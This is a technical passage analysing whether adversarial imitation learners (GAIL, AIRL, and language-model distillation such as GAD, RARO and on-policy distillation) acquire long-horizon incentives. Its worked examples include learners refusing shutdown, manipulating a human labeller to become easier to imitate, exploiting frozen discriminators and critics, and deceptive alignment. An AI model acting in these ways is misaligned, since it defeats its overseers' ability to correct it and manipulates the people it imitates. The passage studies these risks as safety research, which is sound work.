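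The outcome also depends on whether the recovered reward includes actions. If the reward is the expert's advantage, with the matching entropy bonus, the best policy is still the expert's, wherever its actions lead. Changing such a reward can retarget the agent from one action to another, but the number of outcomes each action can lead to has no effect. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions, rather than over final outcomes, among the cases where their results seem less concerning, and say it is also less useful in practice.

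Because this agent's reward is available as a function, an engineer can use it to score the off state and the other lasting states in the new environment, then compare the scores instead of relying on counting. In a small environment, the engineer can also compute the best policy. It remains uncertain whether the trained network pursues the reward it was trained on. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will aim at reward elsewhere.

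### Objections to the theorems' relevance

The most sustained recent criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is much stronger than the claim that they would prefer staying switched on. He points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. This gap matters more for arguments about catastrophe than for narrower questions, such as whether a robot turns left or right at the fork.

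Thorstad's objection to counting itself applies directly to imitation. He argues that the behaviour of agents with shuffled versions of an agent's values is no guide to what that agent will do, unless its values could easily have come out shuffled. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and not drawn from a list of possible shuffles.

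Demonstrations play a similar role for an imitator, so the objection is strong for the first two cases above. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that some shuffles may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Krakovna and Kramar answer that training constrains rewards only in the situations it covers. This is a good reply for states outside the demonstrations, but it still assumes an even spread, now over the rewards that fit the training data. In CoinRun, the agent did learn an unintended goal that training had not ruled out, but the goal was simple and closely related to what the agent had practised, not a random assignment of values to unfamiliar states.

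Thorstad expects more capable systems, trained on broader data, to generalize better than such simple agents. He supports this partly with GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model can produce the right reasons when prompted, but it is weak evidence about what a network trained by reinforcement learning would do, and weaker still about a small robot controller with no moral knowledge.

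His other main challenge is that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the single off state becomes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. At the fork, the agent then has 12 possible lasting outcomes, made up of nine dream states and three rooms. If each gets its own value, the best one is in Dreamland for 75% of shuffles, so most rewards now favour giving up control. One could answer that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives engineers an easy fix, or that a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument, because it relies on knowing something about the agent's values.

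The example carries over to imitation code. DAC represents every ending by a single absorbing state. If the robot's clock kept running while it was off, and the discriminator received the time as input, the same shutdown would be represented by many states. A defender of the theorems could restrict the shuffles to features that plausibly matter to the reward. This would remove the artificial states, but it would require specifying which features a discriminator or reward network responds to. The experiments with irrelevant blocks and gripper colours show that these are hard to guess.

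*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, and formalizes it more generally than the reinforcement learning theorems do. It argues that such results predict behaviour better when agents can expect chances to gain absolute or near-absolute power. A robot choosing between three rooms has no such chance. On that view, the theorems are a poor guide to most of the imitation learners described so far, but could be a better guide to retrained agents with far more control over their surroundings.

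## The dispute over whether adversarial imitation is short-sighted

The power-seeking theorems concern far-sighted learners, and alignment researchers disagree about whether GAIL and AIRL train such learners. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "myopic" for at least three different properties.

### Three definitions of myopic training

One side calls GAIL and AIRL myopic because they learn only from the expert's trajectories, and no expert evaluates what the learner does. The other side says they aren't myopic because γ is above zero. Both sides describe the methods correctly. The researcher who called them myopic agreed that the term was overloaded and listed three conflicting definitions:

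1. A reinforcement learning procedure is myopic if γ = 0.
2. It is myopic if γ = 0 and, in the limit of training, it favours actions only for what they cause. Such a learner would not cooperate with its own past self in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays more, whatever the other player does.
3. A machine learning procedure is myopic if no human looks at the model's output to evaluate it.

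Under the first definition, a learner is short-sighted if its update doesn't credit an action with its later effects. GAIL and AIRL are not short-sighted in this sense at the values of γ that people use. The second definition concerns whether a learner with γ = 0 could still end up serving its later steps by some other route. The other side replied that this definition adds nothing to the first when the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning hold. An experiment described below shows what can happen when they don't.

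Under the third definition, a learner is short-sighted if it can't raise its score by influencing a person who rates it. The definition is modelled on the counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system that gets a score only for answers nobody has read, so an answer can't improve its score by changing what people do. GAIL and AIRL meet this definition because a program does the scoring. The other side objected that most deep reinforcement learning meets it too, since a program usually computes the reward there as well. The first researcher largely accepted this.

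The earlier off-switch example, with logs that stop at shutdown, shows how much the definitions differ. No human looks at the learner's output, so this training is myopic under the third definition, yet the update favours refusing shutdown because refusing leads to later reward.

| | No human rates the output | A human rates the output |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | GAIL with γ set to zero | Approval training |
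| γ above 0 | GAIL and AIRL as normally run | Reinforcement learning on human ratings |

A recent example of approval training is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which Filan (2025) discusses in an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. It trains each action on a human's judgment of whether that action is generally good, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

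### What setting γ to zero achieves

Critics of myopic training argue that γ = 0 doesn't by itself stop a learner from planning. As in IQ-Learn, any approval score M(s,a) is the optimal Q for some reward, in this case

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over actions in the next state. Suppose a supervisor gives the parcel robot 4.74 for the long way, 1 for the shortcut, 5.26 for a delivery in the corridor and 0 for being off. With γ = 0.9 in the formula, R comes out as 0, 1, 1 and 0, the original parcel rewards. A robot trained with γ = 0 on the supervisor's scores therefore learns to avoid the guard, just like one trained with γ = 0.9 on parcels. Whether the robot plans internally is a separate question, and researchers on both sides of this dispute agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking.

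The main reply is that errors in the scores do less damage when γ = 0. If the discriminator scores one state 0.1 too high at every step, staying there forever adds 10 to the return at γ = 0.99, which could outweigh everything else the learner might do. At γ = 0, the same error adds only 0.1, so it can change a decision only when the options' scores were already within 0.1 of each other.

That reply is weaker when the judge has to estimate consequences. The critics imagine a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the judge predicts the rest of the book and is swayed by propaganda in the predicted chapters. The rating then rewards the first step of a long manipulation, even though γ is zero. An imitation score avoids this because it depends on whether the action resembles the expert's, not on where it leads. So γ = 0 probably offers more protection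 in imitation than in approval training. GAIL loses some of that protection because it sums the discriminator's scores, including their errors, over time.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

The best-known argument that adversarial imitation is safe in this respect comes from Paul Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The essay starts with the problem that an AI system with uneven abilities may be able to manipulate its user but unable to copy one, so rating its outputs is risky and plain imitation fails.

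Christiano's scheme involves three participants and a task, such as writing an explanatory document. Hugh, a human, always completes the task. Arthur, an AI system, gets a reward for producing work that passes as Hugh's. Eva, another AI system, plays the role of GAIL's discriminator and tries to tell their work apart. Unlike the expert in GAIL, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, by looking for a way of doing the task that Arthur can copy.

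If this works, Arthur learns whatever lies in the "intersection" of his and Hugh's abilities. If Arthur fails at the task, Eva can tell the two apart, because Hugh always succeeds and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Eva has then divided the ways of doing the task into Hugh's and Arthur's, and neither can find a successful method on the other's side. The intersection can exclude tasks that both can do. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it excludes moving.

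In the version meant for everyday use, Arthur proposes an action x, which the system usually carries out. Occasionally, the system pauses before carrying out x. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing x and produces his own action x′. Eva sees both actions and guesses which one is Arthur's. A correct guess gives Eva 1 and Arthur −1, and a wrong guess does the reverse. Arthur's output maximizes his expected payoff in that round alone.

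Christiano concludes that nothing in the scheme optimizes for external consequences, even implicitly, except Hugh when he decides how to do the task. He adds that if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she can use it as evidence that Arthur produced it, since Hugh very probably wouldn't take such an action. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophic actions.

### Reinforcement learning as a tool for imitation

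A companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, compares the scheme with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, one of the earlier methods that restrict the reward to hand-picked features. In that method, a linear classifier plays Eva's role by separating the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far. A reinforcement learning algorithm plays Arthur's role by searching for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it need not be the expert's real one.

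Christiano describes reinforcement learning as only a technical tool in this method, because the goal is still to imitate. He says the learner will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the linear features can measure. This claim is about the method's best solution, and it agrees with what Ho and Ermon proved for GAIL.

Christiano's own example shows how training can fall short of the best solution. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained to get stars may then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano proposes that the human stop collecting stars, so that the classifier has to find another difference. GAIL's demonstrator can't correct the discriminator in this way.

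### Testing the claim over several rounds

For a single round, Christiano's claim holds up well. The system judges x before carrying it out, and Hugh never sees x, so nothing x would do in the world can affect the payoff. But Eva does read x, so Arthur could still gain from an x that exploits a flaw in her judgment. Christiano acknowledges that Eva and Arthur need to stay roughly evenly matched.

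The claim needs a further argument when payoffs are summed over a series of actions the system carries out. Suppose Arthur faces complicated situations in which Eva guesses correctly 75% of the time, giving him an average payoff of −0.5 per round. One action would permanently simplify his surroundings, so that Eva would be right only half the time and his average payoff would rise to 0. Hugh would never take this action, so Eva is certain to spot it, and Arthur would receive a payoff of −1 for taking it.

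At γ = 0, Arthur does better by carrying on as before. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth −5 and simplifying is worth −1. Simplifying becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 0.5. Training then favours an action for its external consequence, although every payoff comes from the same guessing game.

Eva can't correct this because she compares two responses to the same situation, so she can't penalize Arthur for bringing that situation about. GAIL's discriminator can do so to some extent, since it scores states as well as actions and would give the simplified surroundings a low score if the demonstrations never included them.

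The incentive disappears if Arthur can already match Hugh everywhere, because every round is then worth 0. Christiano's claim therefore extends to whole trajectories at a perfect equilibrium, or if each round is trained with γ = 0 relative to the others. He doesn't claim that this equilibrium can always be reached, and he lists ways a participant can get stuck short of it.

### When people can be made easier to imitate

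So far, the demonstrations have mostly been a fixed recording. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, relies on this when it compares how strongly different training methods encourage an AI system to exploit the "helper" models that train or check it. It subjectively rates this incentive as low for imitation learning, because the training only pushes the system to match a dataset and the closest thing to reward hacking would be overfitting. It rates the incentive as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

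The essay's examples of imitation learning are behavioral cloning and supervised fine-tuning. GAIL is not quite like either. By the essay's reasoning, a helper is at greater risk when it directly provides the training signal, as GAIL's discriminator does.

Researchers discussing the low rating raised a different exception. A learner that acts in the world could accept a worse imitation score for a while to install surveillance or make people more predictable, so that it could imitate them more accurately later. The reply was that behavioral cloning on a fixed dataset doesn't reward this. The loss penalizes installing surveillance because people don't normally do it, and changing how people behave now doesn't alter earlier recordings. But the point was conceded for a learner trained by reinforcement learning to do whatever a human labeller picks in the same state. Such a learner would struggle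 to discover the strategy by trial and error, though one that understood its own situation might well manage it.

Suppose the labeller picks evenly among ten options, so the learner matches one time in ten and earns an average of 0.1 per step. The learner could instead spend one step getting the labeller into the habit of picking the same option 90% of the time, and earn nothing on that step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 1.0 if the learner leaves the labeller alone and 8.1 if it creates the habit. Manipulation earns more whenever γ is above about 0.11.

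The result depends on how training scores a match. If a discriminator compares frequencies instead, a learner that picks each option one time in ten is already indistinguishable from the labeller. The discriminator's output D is 0.5 before and after the manipulation, so the learner gains nothing from it. The learner gains only if the labeller's behaviour varies in ways the learner can't reproduce, perhaps because the labeller has information the learner lacks. This is common in practice.

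GAIL on fixed demonstrations minimizes d(ρ_π, ρ_E), the gap between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, by changing ρ_π. If the demonstrations keep arriving and the learner's actions affect them, ρ_E also depends on π, so the learner can also reduce the gap by changing ρ_E. Then the guarantee that GAIL's best solution is the original expert's policy no longer applies.

Some safety proposals deliberately make a model's outputs part of what it later learns to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one called *imitative amplification*, in which a human answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the process repeats. Hubinger notes that a non-myopic model might give simpler and less useful answers to make the human who consults it easier to predict.

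His remedy is to check the trained model for myopia. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what an idealized group of humans would answer, and non-myopic if it chooses based on the output's consequences. This is a fourth sense of the word, and the only one that describes the trained model. Checking for it requires tools for inspecting what a model computes, because myopic and non-myopic models could produce the same outputs in training.

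### Experiments on hidden incentives

No experiment in these discussions tests whether an adversarial imitator manipulates its demonstrator. The closest evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built small problems in which a learner could improve its performance by causing such a shift, and checked whether learners meant to be short-sighted would do so.

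In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no variance at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it at the next step by the first number's whole variance.

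The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner with γ = 0 plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so a learner should cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if γ = 0.

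Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning settings. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed immediate performance for later gains, even though each learner's update was still short-sighted. The selection step favoured learners that happened to have made their own future easier.

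This matters for imitation because engineers often train several policies and keep the one that performs best. If they judge robots trained with behavioral cloning (BC) by how long each keeps working, they select for staying on, regardless of what the BC loss measures. The update test from the section on methods without reinforcement learning also has to cover this selection among trained policies.

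A second finding is directly relevant to the definitions. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates Q for each action, with γ = 0 and no population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat itself, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. The two estimates can then stay close, and cooperation persists.

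So a learner can satisfy the first definition of myopia but not the second. The learner here fails the second because it can't observe its previous move, which violates the usual assumption that it observes the full state. Robots with cameras and language models with limited context rarely observe the full state, so the second definition is needed in practice.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner has usually left a copy before it can benefit from giving up immediate reward there. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in populations of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

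They also simulated a news site. A small network predicts what each visitor will click and puts one type of article at the top. Seeing an article raises a visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who dislike the top article become less likely to return. The network can therefore improve its accuracy by changing visitors' interests or by driving away the visitors whose clicks it predicts badly. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training with 20 learners made accuracy rise faster, but visitors' interests and the mix of visitors also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor was left.

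This simulation most closely matches the worry about making people predictable, but it is a toy model, and readers would have drifted even without the selection step. The evidence for an added incentive is that selected learners caused more drift than unselected ones at equal accuracy, but this held only above 60% accuracy, and below that they caused less. Context swapping didn't work well here, and the paper offers no other fix.

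### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

All these arguments concern what training rewards. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes an argument about the resulting network, and it applies to BC as much as to GAIL. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network trained to copy them, with a bias toward simple solutions, should learn something like that planning process. It won't learn the process exactly, and a small error may lead it to pursue goals the demonstrator never had. For example, the human may plan over a limited period, while the network learns to plan without that limit.

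The parcel robot shows how training could miss such an error. Its driver might plan with γ = 0.9, while the network learns to plan with γ = 0.999. Both take the long way, so the demonstrations fit both, but they could act very differently in a building where a large reward lay hundreds of steps away. The essay presents all this as a possibility, and acknowledges that small copying errors may be harmless and that engineers could restrict the network so that it can't plan.

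One response is that a discriminator would catch the problem, because even a fairly simple classifier could easily distinguish an imitator that seized control of the laboratory from a human who never does. The proponent of this response accepted that the discriminator would have to generalize well, and that it might need access to the imitator's internal states to spot subtler methods. The essay's defender doubted that anyone would have such an idealized discriminator in time for the systems people will build in the coming decades.

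The experiments on irrelevant cues support that doubt. Detection alone is also a weak deterrent under GAIL's reward. An act that the discriminator identifies with certainty earns 0 instead of the usual 0.69, but this loss happens only once. At γ = 0.99, the learner recovers it if the act raises the reward at every later step by a little over 1%. The stronger deterrent is a continuing loss of reward, which occurs only if the states after the act also look unlike the demonstrations, as a seized laboratory presumably would. The discriminator affects only training, so it can't discourage something the learner first does after deployment.

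### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter answer the planner argument, which they attribute to Krueger, and five other arguments. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

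One reply to the planner argument is that a network has to fit all its training data. A model that copied humans in most situations but planned optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. It would also fit the data worse, because no human plans so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. An advanced algorithm should find any small change that makes the network's explanation of the data more accurate.

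This works well against an imitator that has become an all-out optimizer. It works less well against the original example of a missing time limit, because two planners can behave the same way in every demonstration and still behave differently elsewhere. More varied data would expose more of these differences, which is presumably why Cohen and Hutter confine their claim to advanced imitators.

Cohen and Hutter also confine their argument to supervised learning, and several of their rebuttals depend on this restriction. For example, they attribute to Yudkowsky an argument in which a part of the network that directs its attention seizes control of the world in order to predict better. They reply that this part would have no reason to model the outside world as something it can change, because nothing it did during training had a visible effect outside the computation, and its goal ends when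 the prediction is made. This seems right for BC. But a GAIL policy acts in an environment throughout training, and its actions affect its later inputs and rewards, so a model that left out those effects would serve it badly.

Another rebuttal concerns deceptive alignment, the idea that a network with its own goals might imitate well during training only to avoid being modified. Cohen and Hutter object that the best-known paper on this analysed agents trained by policy gradients on a reinforcement learning objective, and that its conclusions shouldn't be applied to a different algorithm. They also argue that a scheming component would have nothing useful to do in an imitator except approve the imitation, so training should gradually remove it.

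By that standard, their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to GAIL either. GAIL's objective is imitation, but its policy update is the kind they set aside. A component that plans ahead could also help GAIL at every stage, for instance by getting it back to familiar states, and training would then strengthen that component. This removes one of their reasons for thinking deception unlikely, though it doesn't show that deception is likely.

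Their central argument applies to a fully converged GAIL learner in the states its demonstrations cover, because the learner is indistinguishable from the expert there. It has little bearing on a learner stopped partway through training, or one that can change its demonstrators. The argument also concerns human extinction, a much more extreme outcome than the behavior that the incentives at issue here could produce. For example, a robot that occasionally persuaded people not to switch it off would still be a passable imitation of a person.

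## Language models trained on their own outputs to match a teacher

Cohen and Hutter limit their safety argument to supervised learning, but much language-model training now goes beyond it. Developers have a "student" model write its own responses, score them by how closely they match a "teacher" model, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the student. Whether this gives the student long-term incentives depends mostly on how much of the later text counts toward each token's credit.

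### Text as states and actions

Fine-tuning a language model on a teacher's responses is BC, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, but when used, it has to continue its own text. This is BC's usual weakness, which language-model researchers call *exposure bias*.

If the model only writes text, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, and the end of the response is the absorbing state. An action can then affect later states only by changing the text the model conditions on. This can still matter a lot, since a bad first step can ruin a proof. But an incentive to reach certain states is only an incentive to steer the response, for instance toward a subject on which the student can imitate the teacher more easily.

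When a language model can use tools, the transition probabilities depend on the outside world. The result of a command enters the model's context, and the command may also delete a file or send someone a message. Training that credits earlier actions for later scores can therefore favour a command for its effects on the outside world.

How far ahead credit extends depends on how training defines an episode. If training scores each reply separately, on prompts from a fixed dataset, no reply gets credit for making later prompts easier. If it scores a session of fifty commands as a single response, the first command gets credit for everything that follows in the session.

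### A discriminator that scores whole responses

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, without token probabilities. As *SODA* (2026) notes, the usual way to copy such a model is BC on its responses. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which applies GAIL's idea to text:

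1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, and train a discriminator alongside it.
2. Have the student write eight responses to each prompt x.
3. Let the discriminator give each whole response y a single score, f(x,y).
4. Make responses that scored above their group's average more probable, and the others less probable.
5. Retrain the discriminator to score the teacher's response above the student's, then return to step 2.

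Step 5 minimizes −log σ(f(x,y_T) − f(x,y_S)), where y_T is the teacher's response, y_S is the student's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In step 4, every token in a response gets the same weight, so an early token gets full credit for the text it leads to. This amounts to reinforcement learning with γ = 1 within a response.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score is

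f(x,y) = log[π_T(y|x)/π(y|x)] + c(x),

where π_T is the teacher, π is the student and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The first term is AIRL's inner reward for a whole response, and maximizing its average minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. If the student matches the teacher, the score is the same for every response to a prompt, so the reward is flat, as it is in GAIL.

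Step 4 compares responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels out. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a longer response doesn't receive more scores. The survival and termination biases caused by the sign of GAIL's reward therefore don't arise here.

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, five open models as students, and about 200,000 prompts from real chats. GPT-4o graded the answers against its own reference answers, and a score of 50 means equal quality. The table shows results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, on held-out chat prompts and on Dolly, a set of instructions from a different source.

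| Model | Chat score | Chat length (tokens) | Dolly score | Dolly length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student after BC | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

GAD scored higher than BC for all five students on all four test sets, and human raters usually preferred its answers. But GAD imitated the teacher less closely on two measures. The GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's on the chat prompts and 77% longer on Dolly, while BC's were close to the teacher's length. BC's answers also shared more word sequences with the teacher's. The extra length may have helped GAD's scores, since a grader can mistake length for quality.

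Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two of the students and three other graders. GAD's average lead over BC ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the grader.

### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues also tested what happens without step 5. They trained a student by BC, trained a discriminator on that student's responses, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student was exploiting it by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike the teacher's typical responses. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of updates.

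Even a perfect discriminator would keep the student from matching the teacher if it were frozen. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. A perfect discriminator then scores A higher than B by log 16, or about 2.77. If it stays frozen, A always scores higher, and the student learns never to give B. If training updates the discriminator, the gap shrinks to zero when the student gives A 80% of the time, and B scores higher once the student gives A more often than that.

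A real discriminator also scores some responses wrongly, and freezing it leaves those errors in place. It was trained on one particular student's responses, which probably included few rambling answers of 1,300 tokens, so its scores for such answers were largely unreliable. Further training then moved the student toward some answers that were scored too high. This failure differs from survival bias because each response gets one score regardless of length.

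Updating the discriminator helps only if it is neither too weak nor too strong for the student. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's initial training, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below BC's 49.2. When they gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, its score fell from 48.9 to 47.8.

### A discriminator that forgets

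A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can forget earlier mistakes. For example, if the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator sees only refusals and may no longer recognize invented facts by the time they return. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons. The student still learns only from fresh responses.

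This improved average scores over GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points across both students and all three graders. In one training run of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the student's. With GAD, this accuracy fell below 50% six times, meaning the discriminator was scoring the student's response higher more often than the teacher's. With older comparisons included, accuracy fell below 50% once.

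The remedy can make the student overshoot the teacher. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the older responses are evenly split between the two. While the student still gives A only 20% of the time, mixing them in makes the reward less extreme by reducing A's lead from 2.77 to 2.01. But once the student matches the teacher, A still leads by 0.77, so the reward still favors giving A more often. The overshoot lasts only until newer responses replace the old ones, which doesn't take long because the pool covers only about the last 16 updates.

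In that run, the discriminator distinguished the student from the teacher with an average accuracy of about 90% for both methods, so the reward was far from flat. These students resemble the partly trained imitators discussed earlier, to which neither the guarantees for perfect imitation nor the power-seeking theorems apply.

### Reasoning that no one demonstrated

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, an adversarial method for training models to reason using only experts' final answers. The student writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Given the question, the student's answer and the expert's answer, a critic labels one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. The student receives a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The same language model serves as both student and critic.

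As in BC, the underlying goal is to make the expert's answers probable. But the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Reinforcement learning avoids computing that sum, which has far too many terms to add up.

The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the expert's answers and, where a program can check answers, with reinforcement learning on correctness. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. For poetry, the figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

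| Task and model size | BC | RARO | RL on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, the model learned to try a combination, find that the result was too high, and try another. In one example it succeeded on the twentieth attempt. The BC model did not search this way. The demonstrations contained no reasoning and the critic never sees any, so a reasoning token can receive credit only through the answer it leads to. This is a long-horizon incentive as defined here, and it produced purposeful behaviour absent from the demonstrations. The incentive operated only within the model's own text and helped on these tasks.

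The student could also exploit the critic. In normal training, half of the critic's examples come from a store of all past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the student learned to cycle through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. The critic's rewards swung widely from about 300 updates on, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as BC's 35.7%. Even with the store, rewards oscillated on the poetry task.

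### The teacher's probabilities as the reward

If developers can run the teacher themselves, they don't need a discriminator. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response and the teacher reports how probable it finds each token. *KL for a KL* (2026) gives the reward for a token aₜ, written after text sₜ, as

rₜ = log π_T(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1 and 0.47 when the teacher gives it 0.8. The sum of these rewards over a response, averaged over the student's responses, equals −KL(π‖π_T). Maximizing this average therefore minimizes the same reverse KL divergence as training against an ideal GAD discriminator would.

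By 2026, many developers were using the method. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists public reports on the Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 models that describe it or close variants. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers used it to combine several specialist models into one. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, added it to the Miles training framework. In LMSYS's first experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for solving the task.

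Much of the appeal of on-policy distillation is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites the Qwen team's results on a mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

### Crediting one token or the whole response

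The full reverse KL divergence depends on whole responses, so its gradient gives each token credit for every later reward as well as its own. MiniLLM, an early on-policy method that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from this sequence-level objective. Most current implementations count only the token's own reward. Fu and colleagues put both on one scale by weighting each token by

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

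This is the sequence-level method at γ = 1 and the token-level method at γ = 0. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the token-level update as a biased substitute for the sequence-level update because it leaves out the later terms.

The two versions have the same best solution if the student can copy the teacher perfectly. A student that does so has an expected total reward of zero from every state, as with AIRL's advantage reward, so it gains nothing by steering toward any particular text.

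They differ when a perfect copy is impossible. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the exact solution for a student that has to match several teachers at once. Suppose two teachers each begin a response with A half the time and B half the time. They agree about everything that follows A, but after B they choose one more token, X or Y. The first teacher picks X 90% of the time, and the second picks it 10% of the time.

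After B, the student's best compromise is to pick X and Y equally often, for an average penalty of 0.51. Under the token-level method, that penalty doesn't affect the first token, and the student begins with A half the time. Under the sequence-level method, the penalty multiplies the weight of B by e^(−0.51), or 0.6, so the student begins with A 62.5% of the time, although neither teacher prefers A.

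The same calculation applies when there is a single teacher and the student is too small to copy it. With sequence-level credit, the student drifts away from subjects on which it imitates the teacher badly. This is the language-model version of returning to familiar situations, and setting γ = 0 removes this effect from the update.

Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor γ to zero "for simplicity". In a footnote, the lab describes values above zero as more mathematically correct but reports that they did not improve performance in practice. It gives no figures, and performance on mathematics problems wouldn't show whether a higher γ changed which subjects the student steered toward.

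Fu and colleagues give a statistical reason. For a response of T tokens, their worst-case bound on the variance of the update grows as T² for the token-level method and T⁴ for the sequence-level method. The sequence-level bound grows faster because each of the T terms in that update contains up to T rewards. In a small simulated task, higher values of γ made training noisier, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily toward its target.

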